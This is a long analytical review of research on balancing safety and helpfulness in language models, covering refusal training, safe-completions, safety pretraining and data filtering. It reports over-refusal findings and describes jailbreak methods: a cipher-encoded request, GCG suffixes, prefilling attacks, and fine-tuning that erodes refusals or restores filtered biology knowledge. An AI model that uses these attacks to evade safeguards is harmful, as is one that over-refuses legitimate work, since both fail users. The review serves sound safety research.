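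In one example, a user asked o1 for an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site. The user had encoded the request with a letter-substitution cipher and told o1 not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request, identified the trick, and reasoned through the rule on helping people break the law. It then refused.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on XSTest's safe prompts and on StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks, or attempts to get round safety training. It reports that o1 achieved a better tradeoff between answering safe prompts and resisting jailbreaks, which suggests that o1 was better at telling harmful requests from safe ones. But o1 was also a stronger reasoner than the other models, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from its safety training.

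Researchers outside OpenAI had more mixed results with open models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the safety reasoning of seven "teacher" models. OpenAI had instead trained its models on their own reasoning. With a teacher of only 1.5 billion parameters, the largest student lost about half of its general ability, measured with maths and knowledge tests.

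The students also kept some unsafe behaviour. Often, when a student gave an unsafe answer, more than half of eight answers to the same request were safe. The student's internal state was also closer to that of the model before safety training when its answer was unsafe. When the researchers generated eight answers and kept the one least like the original model, attack success rates fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests. Scores fell by about 8% in maths and 11% in general knowledge.

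This result supports the concern that late training leaves dangerous behaviour in place. However, the students had gone through chat training before the experiment, so the remaining behaviour may not come from pretraining.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's deliberative alignment training for o3 still taught the model to choose between complying and refusing. In its chains of thought, o3 described the first fireworks request as a technical calculation for pyrotechnics, so it answered. It described the blunter one as a request for instructions on using an explosive or incendiary device, which its rules prohibited, so it refused.

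For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues changed both the rules and the training. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on illegal activity, models had to refuse any prompt that seemed to seek advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the model considers whether its response would make it materially easier to cause harm. If a user asks how car thieves work, the model can therefore give a broad overview of well-known methods, but not instructions. Stated intent still matters, so if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

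Fine-tuning teaches the model to choose between three kinds of reply. It can answer in full, give general guidance without operational details, or refuse with a brief reason and suggest alternatives. OpenAI calls the approach safe-completion training. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the reply's helpfulness, $h$, and another scores its compliance with the safety policy, $s$. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is their product:

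$$r = h \times s$$

A reply can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or offering useful alternatives. The table applies the formula to possible replies to the fireworks request, using invented scores.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation and parts list | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safety standards, data sheets and a blank circuit template | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
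| The same, plus one rough value | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Adding the two scores would give substantial rewards to both the full calculation (1.0) and the bare refusal (1.1), but multiplying them gives both almost nothing. GPT-5's actual reply was like the third response, a form of selective disclosure.

As the last row shows, a minor violation of the safety policy can increase the reward if it makes the reply sufficiently more helpful. The formula is therefore less strict than the aim Yuan and colleagues describe, which is to maximise helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints".

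### How safe-completions compare with refusals

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. The models had the same architecture, pretraining and amount of safety training, and the rest of their post-training was also the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

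They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four replies to each. A reasoning model judged the user's intent from the prompt, marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe replies from 1 to 4. The table compares the safe-completion models with the refusal-trained ones.

| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 and o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 and o3 |
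|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Unclear (dual-use) | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Over 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Much higher |

The controlled pair is strong evidence against the claim that lateness alone explains the tradeoff. Changing only the safety part of post-training made a model more helpful and, on dual-use requests, safer. The one exception was malicious requests about illegal activity, on which the safe-completion model was slightly less safe. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor ones, which could result from a reward that tolerates small violations.

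The gain in helpfulness was largest on malicious requests, where a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and useful alternatives score 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two by refusing more constructively, without reducing over-refusal. On harmless requests, where over-refusal occurs, the controlled pair differed only slightly.

Rating only the safe replies also makes the gap look larger. Suppose a refusal-trained model gives an unsafe full answer to one dual-use request and refuses another. Only the refusal counts, so its average helpfulness is 1. A safe-completion model that partly answers both requests averages 3. If unsafe replies counted too, the refusal-trained model would average 2.5. Rating only safe replies also excludes o3's full answer about the fireworks, though an honest technician would probably have found it the most useful.

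A test with human reviewers avoids this problem because the reviewers compared the helpfulness of all the replies, safe or not. For 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, three to five reviewers judged each pair of replies without seeing OpenAI's policies.

| Comparison | Replies rated safe | Reply judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| Controlled pair: refusals | 87% | 30% |
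| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer replies from the safe-completion model than from its refusal-trained counterpart. They gave that rating to half as many replies from GPT-5 as from o3.

Unsafe answers from the safe-completion models tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a model graded 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. An ordinary attack success rate would miss this difference because it counts a vague answer and a detailed protocol as the same failure if both break the rules. On the same prompts, the controlled pair were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

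These gains probably come more from giving models a finer range of answers between refusal and full compliance than from making them better at identifying malicious users. A model that gives every user the same overview of car theft doesn't need to identify which users plan to steal a car. *ALTSTEER* relies even more on the quality of the reply. Its steering method aims to keep a model's decisions about what to refuse the same while making the refusals more explanatory and constructive. This could make a mistaken refusal less frustrating, but the user still wouldn't get the answer.

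OpenAI's own policies and graders also shaped the automated results. Its new policy allows general overviews that the old one would have prohibited, so some of the extra helpfulness may come from more permissive rules. Plaut's independent test of agents found that GPT-5 was an exception to the linear tradeoff, but it can't show whether safe-completions were the cause.

### Training on mixed requests

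Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that the conflict comes from prompts that test only one goal. A safe reply to an entirely harmful request can offer little help. When they gave a model such requests, more than 30% of its replies got the lowest helpfulness score. Generating 64 replies per request instead of 16 didn't solve the problem.

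The MORA method combines a harmful request with an unrelated harmless one. In one example, the user asks how to get a legally parked car towed, then asks about the distorted thoughts that cognitive behavioural therapy addresses. A good reply refuses the first request and answers the second.

A language model writes four versions of each combined request, and the model in training replies eight times to each. A classifier marks the replies as safe or unsafe, and a reward model scores their quality. The researchers select the version with the largest gap between the best safe reply and the worst unsafe one, then use DPO to train the model to prefer the safe reply. These are the results for a version of Llama 3.

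| Training | Harmful requests handled safely | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 47% | 50% |
| DPO for harmlessness only | 90% | 36% |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 38% | 77% |
| DPO for both together | 56% | 71% |
| MORA for both together | 97% | 79% |
| MORA, harmlessness then helpfulness | 99% | 73% |
| MORA, helpfulness then harmlessness | 100% | 64% |

The win rate is the share of comparisons on general instructions in which a judge model rated the trained model's answer more helpful, regardless of harm. By this measure, training for both goals together with MORA did not reduce helpfulness. But when the researchers trained for one goal at a time, the model was 9 points less helpful if harmlessness came last than if it came first.

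The harmful requests came from AdvBench, which consists of openly harmful prompts, and the researchers didn't report a test of over-refusal. It is therefore unclear whether the model learned to separate harmful requests from harmless ones or still refuses many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Protecting other abilities during safety training

OGPSA, the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, changes the parameter updates instead of the prompts. It uses 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones to calculate the directions in which updates would most affect performance on each set. It then removes the part of every safety update that lies along those directions. For example, if an update would move the model 3 units along a protected direction and 4 units at right angles to it, only the 4 units remain. OGPSA recalculates the directions every few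 steps because they change as the model learns.

The main tests of helpfulness are IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and a multiple-choice test of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The table shows IFEval and StrongREJECT scores before safety training, after ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO, and after the same stages with OGPSA.

| Model and test | Before | Ordinary training | With OGPSA |
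|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 64% | 52% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, safety under jailbreaks | 45% | 96% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 67% | 43% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety under jailbreaks | 57% | 100% | 94% |

OGPSA prevented almost all of Qwen's loss on IFEval without reducing its safety under jailbreaks. It prevented about 60% of Llama's loss, but Llama became somewhat less safe than after ordinary training.

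The paper also reports that OGPSA increased the average gain across ten safety and ability tests from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. These averages are misleading because they give equal weight to the percentage change on each test, including tests with very low scores. On SimpleQA, a factual test, Qwen answered 0.5% of the questions correctly after ordinary training and 3.0% with OGPSA. That small difference accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points added to its average gain. For Llama, the change on SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire increase.

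The instruction-following results are better evidence that late safety training doesn't have to reduce general ability so much. They don't settle the question of over-refusal, because the researchers used only XSTest's unsafe prompts.

### Finding an update that helps both goals

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with separate updates for helpfulness and harmlessness. A common approach adds the two updates, weighted by how much the developer values each goal, but the combined update can make the model worse at one of them.

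Suppose the best update for helpfulness is one step east, while the best for harmlessness is one step west and one step north. If we weight the helpfulness update by 0.8 and the harmlessness update by 0.2, their sum is 0.6 steps east and 0.2 steps north. This improves helpfulness but reduces harmlessness, because the eastward movement lowers harmlessness more than the northward movement raises it. An update of 0.3 steps east and 0.5 steps north would improve both.

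The RACO method searches near the weighted sum for the update that most helps whichever goal would benefit least. This correction can go too far towards a goal that the developer considers less important, so RACO caps each goal's weight in the correction at the weight the developer chose.

Chen and colleagues trained four models with 4 billion parameters, including base and chat versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, on BeaverTails. This dataset contains pairs of answers to sensitive questions, with separate labels for which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless. Two judge models scored the trained models' answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness scores therefore measure how helpful the models are on sensitive questions, whereas MORA and OGPSA were tested on general instructions.

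Across five weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, RACO generally achieved a better tradeoff than two competing methods. When harmlessness had a high weight, RACO was slightly less harmless than the competitors but much more helpful. GPT-5.1 also compared the answers, giving priority to harmlessness. When RACO and the competing methods weighted both goals equally, GPT-5.1 chose RACO's answers in 47% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model being trained and the competing method.

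The researchers prove that, under standard assumptions, no small update can improve both goals at any point where RACO's training settles. Different training data or a different starting model could still lead to a better frontier.

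## Pretraining on rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons

If the tradeoff between harmlessness and helpfulness arises because models learn safety late in training, models that learn it during pretraining should be both safer and more useful than models that learn it afterwards. Researchers have tested this by changing the pretraining text, but they have measured safety much more thoroughly than usefulness.

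### Marking good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues ran an early test in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to discourage them from producing offensive text, personal information and badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code in the training data. In conditional training, the most successful method, the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one based on its score. The model still learned from the bad text, but it also learned to associate that text with the "bad" marker. The researchers then started the finished model's output with the "good" marker to get acceptable text.

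When an ordinary model wrote freely, its passages had an average 1.4% probability of being offensive, according to the scorer. Conditional training reduced this to 0.1%, with little effect on general language ability. The conditionally trained models were slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage and about as good on a set of language-understanding tests, but they did worse on a programming test.

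Korbak and colleagues also varied when the markers began. Some models had ordinary pretraining for the first 50% or 90% of the tokens and saw markers only in the rest. A model that saw markers throughout produced 0.0013 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 when markers began halfway through and 0.0023 when they appeared only in the last tenth. The researchers then had another language model search for prompts that drew out personal information. It needed ten rounds to get as much from the model that saw markers throughout as it got in one round from a model that saw them only late in training.

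Starting earlier worked better, but it also meant more training on marked text. The three models were trained on about 3.3 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.3 billion marked tokens, from the earliest start to the latest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. It also didn't test over-refusal, because these models only continued text and were given no requests to refuse.

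### How harmless fine-tuning erodes safety

Researchers have since judged early safety training mainly by how well it survives further training. Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can make a model less safe even when the new data is harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca's ordinary instructions and then tested it on 330 harmful ones. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave 31.8% of the replies the highest score for harmfulness. Mixing 250 to 1,000 examples of safe replies into the fine-tuning data lowered this to 20–22%, but the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning.

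Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against harmlessness. Cao and colleagues later found that such models still recognise harmful requests, which makes one kind of forgetting unlikely.

How much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends heavily on the data. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After fine-tuning on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began its answer with a plan, but after the same amount of training on GSM8K's school maths problems, it still refused. The researchers fine-tuned seven chat models three times on each dataset. Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs, while GSM8K did so in only one of the seven models.

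This matters because the pretraining studies below all use GSM8K as their harmless dataset. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K raised attack success in 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models, so it isn't always a mild test. But a method that protects a small model during fine-tuning on maths problems might still fail with general instructions, which do more damage in most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested.

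### The Safety Pretraining recipe

Maini and colleagues tried to build safety into pretraining with SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on about 600 billion tokens. They changed what most of the harmful text taught the model, rather than only marking it as harmful.

The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Two smaller models then scored the rest of the corpus, and the researchers used the higher score for each page because they preferred false alarms to missed harm.

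Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts and adding context. One original page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota and website text inviting comments. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and why it happened. Other pages became podcasts or classroom lectures. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens of text.

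Pages that scored 4 or 5 became the refusal dialogues. The researchers then had a model rewrite these dialogues as articles that teach the same moral lesson, in the style of a blog or an educational website.

The researchers also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages, at about 5% of the positions. The tag never appeared in safe text, so the model learned to predict it only around harmful material. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses these predictions to steer the model's output. At each step, it compares several continuations by how likely the model is to produce the tag next. It discards the half with the highest probabilities, then keeps the most natural of the rest. If four continuations have tag probabilities of 40%, 20%, 5% and 1%, SafeBeam discards the first two, even if the first is the most natural.

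SafeBeam discards half of the continuations at every step, even when the request is harmless and every continuation is safe, so it could make ordinary answers worse without causing any refusals.

All the models then had nearly the same post-training, which included two public safety datasets. Maini and colleagues did this so that the model pretrained on raw web text would be a strong baseline. Their experiment therefore compares late safety training with a combination of early and late training, and doesn't test early training alone.

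### What each ingredient added

Before post-training, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model. After post-training, attack success was low for every model. The differences reappeared after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
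| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags and SafeBeam | About 8% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten text made the model safer than training on everything had.

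Their figures also don't support their description of moral education as bringing the largest gain. The moral lessons lowered attack success by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten text. The lessons were added last, when attack success was already lower, but they also reduced what remained by a smaller share than the refusals did, 20% against 25%. A different order might have produced a different ranking. The ingredients also overlap, because the refusal dialogues already give reasons and the moral lessons are rewrites of those dialogues. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether teaching reasons works better than teaching refusals, which the content version of the artifact claim depends on.

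The tags produced the largest single improvement, but pretraining may account for only part of it, because SafeBeam also changes how the finished model generates text. *Beyond Safe Data* describes the tags as much less effective without SafeBeam.

Maini and colleagues tested whether it matters when the tags are introduced. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model pretrained with tags, compared with about 30% for a standard model given tags only during instruction tuning. The researchers take this as proof that late training doesn't remove what a model has learned in pretraining.

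Timing may not explain the whole 22-point gap between the early-tag and late-tag models. The late-tag model had standard pretraining, which seems to mean that it also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. Those alone brought attack success down to 20%, so they could explain nearly half of the gap. It is fairer to compare each model with a similar one that had no tags. By that measure, late tags reduced attack success by about a quarter, from 38.8% to 30%, and early tags reduced it by more than half, from 20% to 8%. This still favours early tags, but the early-tag model also saw tags in post-training and saw far more of them overall.

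### The evidence on helpfulness

To measure over-refusal, Maini and colleagues gave each model 300 PHTest prompts that sound harmful but aren't. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals.

They describe the effect on helpfulness inconsistently. In the introduction they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" and refer readers to the results, where they find no apparent loss. In the caption of the relevant chart, they describe helpfulness as maintained or improved. With only 300 prompts, a difference of five percentage points between two models could be due to chance, so the test could miss a modest loss or gain.

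General ability held up better. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.8% with raw web text and 42.9% with the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. Some of these tests reveal little because the models scored close to chance, with about 20% on a commonsense test with five options per question and about 28% on a general-knowledge test with four. Scores on other tests were high enough for a serious loss to be visible, such as 77.2% and 76.3% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. These figures don't cover the version with tags and SafeBeam, which had by far the lowest attack success.

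Outside tests of the released models had mixed results. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) reports that refusals of harmless prompts stayed mostly low. In *Beyond Safe Data*, SafeLM did worse than a similar model whose only deliberate safety training came in post-training.

| Test | SafeLM | Safety in post-training only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless Alpaca requests answered | 89% | 94% |
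| Precise instructions followed (IFEval) | 13% | 27% |
| Answers preferred to a reference answer | 38% | 23% |

The researchers blame SafeLM's low IFEval score on severe over-refusal. However, the two models had different post-training data, which can strongly affect how well a model follows precise instructions. SafeLM was also pretrained on six times as much text, which may be why judges preferred its answers more often. The comparison therefore can't show that safety pretraining caused the over-refusal.

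### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing more systematically. Their team overlaps with that of Maini and colleagues, and they used the same ingredients, model size and amount of text. They added the rewritten text and refusals, with warning tags in some runs, at the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%. Until then, each model trained on only the safest text. A fourth model trained on only the safest text throughout and is shown as 100% in the table.

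| Start of safety material | Tokens remaining | Average on seven ability tests | Trivia questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| 100% | None | 36.1% | 6.0% |

Introducing the rewritten pages early didn't reduce general ability and may have improved it. More than half of the advantage over the two latest starts comes from the trivia test, probably because the safest text leaves out many facts that the rewritten pages put back. A model that starts earlier sees more of those pages, so the gain may come from the amount of extra text rather than its timing.

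The best time to start for safety depended on how the researchers generated the answers. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before fine-tuning, and those that started at 20% were the safest after fine-tuning on GSM8K. With SafeBeam, an immediate start was best both before and after fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model benefits from learning general language before safety, but that SafeBeam needs a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which takes longer to build.

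Even the SafeBeam result did not hold against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. Against this attack, models using SafeBeam were more robust if they had started at 20% or 60%. With ordinary sampling, the starting time made no noticeable difference.

The effect on over-refusal also depended on decoding. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often with harmless requests from Alpaca. With SafeBeam, the decoding method that made an early start most effective for safety, the small tradeoff reappeared. An earlier start led to slightly more refusals, although the answers the model did give were more often helpful.

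Starting earlier also made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe web text using the model's internal states, especially with tags. This could matter for over-refusal, because a model is less likely to extend refusals from one request to another if it represents the two differently. But the classifier was separating web pages, not harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

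Sam and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier start also meant more safety material. They argue that quantity can't be the whole explanation, because more material didn't consistently make models safer. That is a fair point, but it doesn't establish that timing is responsible, since models may be safest with an intermediate amount of safety material.

The study also lacks the most important comparison for testing the timing version of the artifact claim, which holds that harmful patterns learned early are hard to remove later. That test needs some models to train on raw web text first and on the safety material afterwards. The models that started the safety material late had instead spent the earlier part of pretraining on the safest text available, so they had few harmful patterns to remove.

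### Safety judgements inside the text

*Beyond Safe Data* describes a different method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, developed partly because a model can still use the facts in a rewritten page to cause harm.

The researchers demonstrated this weakness in a synthetic world of invented drugs and health effects. A model could learn that a particular drug causes heart failure, but it was supposed to refuse when asked to name a drug that does. The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters and rewrote the dangerous statements as warnings. When an attacker supplied the first word or tag of the answer, the model named a correct drug for 43% of harmful requests, and for 62% after harmless fine-tuning. Deleting the dangerous statements and adding safety judgements reduced these figures to 8% and 2%. Deletion alone gave 31% and 43%, so most of the improvement over rewriting came from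 the judgements.

In the real-text experiments, the researchers divided each pretraining document into segments of a few sentences. After each segment, they inserted a short reflection that labelled it safe or unsafe and named the type of harm. A small classifier supplied the labels. The researchers ended the document after an unsafe segment so that the model would learn to stop once it had written something harmful. They also added the same kind of reflections to the post-training data.

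They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with reflections in pretraining, post-training, both or neither. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with under two kinds of attack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there.

| Reflections in | Prefilling attack | GCG, first test set | GCG, second test set |
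|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64% | 21% | 36% |
| Pretraining only | 65% | 22% | 60% |
| Post-training only | 18% | 5% | 7% |
| Both stages | 7% | 3% | 2% |

Reflections in pretraining alone gave no protection. Reflections in post-training alone achieved 82% to 89% of the total reduction in risk, depending on the attack, and adding them to pretraining as well achieved the rest. That addition cut the risk remaining after post-training by a substantial proportion, so the early training was useful, but only once post-training had taught the model to use it in conversation.

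A model with reflections in both pretraining and post-training recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for one with reflections only in post-training. Judging from the reported precision, it also raised about 2.7 times as many false alarms, so some of its advantage came from greater caution. Because the model stops when it judges its own text to be unsafe, a false alarm can cut off a harmless answer.

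That didn't seem to happen often with ordinary requests. The model with reflections in both stages gave acceptable answers to 96% of 300 harmless Alpaca prompts, compared with 94% for the model without reflections. On general knowledge and language tests, the first model averaged 46.8% and the second 47.6%. Both differences are small. The paper doesn't report these figures for the model with reflections only in post-training, so it can't show whether teaching the same behaviour earlier makes a model more or less helpful.

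Early reflections also gave no clear advantage after harmless fine-tuning. Both versions stayed safe after training on GSM8K. They diverged only after fine-tuning on harmful answers, when the model soon lost reflections it had learned only in post-training but kept those it had also learned in pretraining.

These tests assume that the model's provider controls the fine-tuning. The researchers mixed about 30 examples of the original post-training data into each dataset and started every answer with the marker that opens a reflection. Without these measures, fine-tuning can still erode safety that begins in pretraining. For the model with reflections in both stages, omitting both measures raised attack success from 0% to 21% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 80% after harmful fine-tuning.

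### How far the studies isolate timing

None of these studies isolates the effect of when safety training happens. The assistants that received early safety training also received more safety training in total, and they all had late safety training as well. A clean test would give identical models the same safety texts, repeated the same number of times, either early in pretraining, late in pretraining or only in post-training. The models would otherwise learn from the same raw web text, and researchers would measure both attack success and refusals of difficult harmless requests.

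The claim about usefulness is especially hard to judge because of the harmless requests used to test it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, a model without early reflections already answered 94% of the Alpaca requests acceptably, so no method could add more than six points. Harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones leave more room for improvement, and over-refusal usually occurs on them. Only Maini and colleagues tested over-refusal on such requests, using 300 prompts from PHTest.

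Model size is another reason for caution. Most of the assistants had 1.7 billion parameters, and models of that size learn relatively little from a small amount of post-training data. Safety Reflection Pretraining tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and using reflections in both pretraining and post-training worked better at every size than using them only in post-training. But the post-training-only model improved quickly at recognising unsafe text as size increased, which narrowed the gap. Models many times larger might gain less from starting in pretraining.

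The studies moderately support the timing version's claim about safety. Adding safety material to pretraining made small models harder to attack, and in Maini and colleagues' experiments it also made their safety more likely to survive harmless fine-tuning. The claim about usefulness has much weaker support. The timing version predicts a clear gain on both measures, but at best, early safety training left general ability the same or slightly lower and slightly increased compliance with easy requests.

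## Removing harmful material from the training data

The rewritten web pages in SafeLM's corpus kept the original facts, so a model could still learn something dangerous from them. Deleting dangerous material before pretraining is more drastic. A model that never learns a dangerous fact can't reveal it, however cleverly someone asks, and its developer has less reason to train it to refuse. Filtering happens early and also teaches no refusals, so its success wouldn't favour one version of the artifact claim over the other.

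### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in midtraining. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover neighbouring subjects, such as the genetics of viruses that could cause pandemics.

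The filter used a list of technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, which a language model extracted from thousands of scientific papers on these subjects. It flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. The strict version deleted every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in pretraining and 9.4% in midtraining. A milder version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept about half of those in the midtraining data.

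| Filtering | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, options not shown together | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict in pretraining, milder in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either version of the biology test. The filtered models scored about the same when they couldn't compare the answer options. When they could, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, possibly because the options contain clues. The general scores barely changed. Almost all of the apparent gain in the last row comes from one reading test, so it probably isn't a benefit of filtering.

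The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, over ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. This is good evidence for the timing version's claim about safety, at least where safety means that the model doesn't know something.

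The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could go further. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power. WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

Filtering gives much less protection when the information is in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could see the abstract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, raises the same concern about models that can search the web. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so answering them shows that the models could understand a text but doesn't show that they could reason like a virologist. Adding circuit breaking to filtering made the models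 worse at using the abstracts, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

### What a biosecurity researcher loses

Suppose a researcher at a public health lab wants to know which mutations would suggest that bird flu is adapting to spread among mammals, so that the lab can watch for them. One of WMDP-Bio's sample questions is on nearly the same topic. An assistant trained to refuse might turn her down, but she would know that she had to look elsewhere or ask the developer for access. An assistant trained on filtered data might say that it doesn't know, or it might give a wrong answer, which is worse than a refusal if she doesn't notice the mistake.

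Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, saw this kind of failure when they removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models of that size have too little knowledge of weapons to test. Some of the filtered models' answers to common health questions were repetitive nonsense, and others were coherent but false, such as one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A larger assistant with better post-training might more often respond that it lacks the information.

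The researcher could paste the relevant papers into her prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that the assistant could then find the answer. But she would have to know which papers to paste, and the assistant could no longer point out something from a paper she hadn't read, which may be the main reason she asked.

XSTest wouldn't detect this loss, because the assistant hasn't refused anything. Tests of general ability would hardly detect it either. MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects, one of which is virology. If a model's virology score fell from 45% to the 25% expected from guessing, and every subject counted equally, its average would fall by only

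$$\frac{45 - 25}{57} \approx 0.35 \text{ percentage points}$$

In their main comparison, O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their scores for both general knowledge and harmless biology, because these subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. That is a reasonable way to check whether the filter damaged unrelated abilities, and they claim no more than that. But the abilities this researcher needs are closely related to the ones they removed.

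The filter also deleted material with no obvious connection to weapons. Even the milder version removed a study of patients with hepatitis B, a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, and an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that Covid had cut short. The researchers acknowledge that their filters probably have a high false positive rate, which they expect better classifiers to reduce.

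A better classifier wouldn't help with the bird flu question, because the same fact is useful for both surveillance and attack. In Mattsson and colleagues' game, filtering corresponds to an adviser who says nothing and so helps neither side.

### More precise filters

Anthropic tested filtering on a broader range of weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The team used a classifier to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deleted those above a threshold. The filtered model scored 30.8% on a test of dangerous knowledge, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered model. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose didn't fall significantly.

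The unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that knows much more. A developer could remove more data by lowering the threshold, but harmless chemistry and biology suffered most when the filter was too aggressive. Changing the threshold therefore trades helpfulness against harmlessness, much as changing the number of refusals does in post-training.

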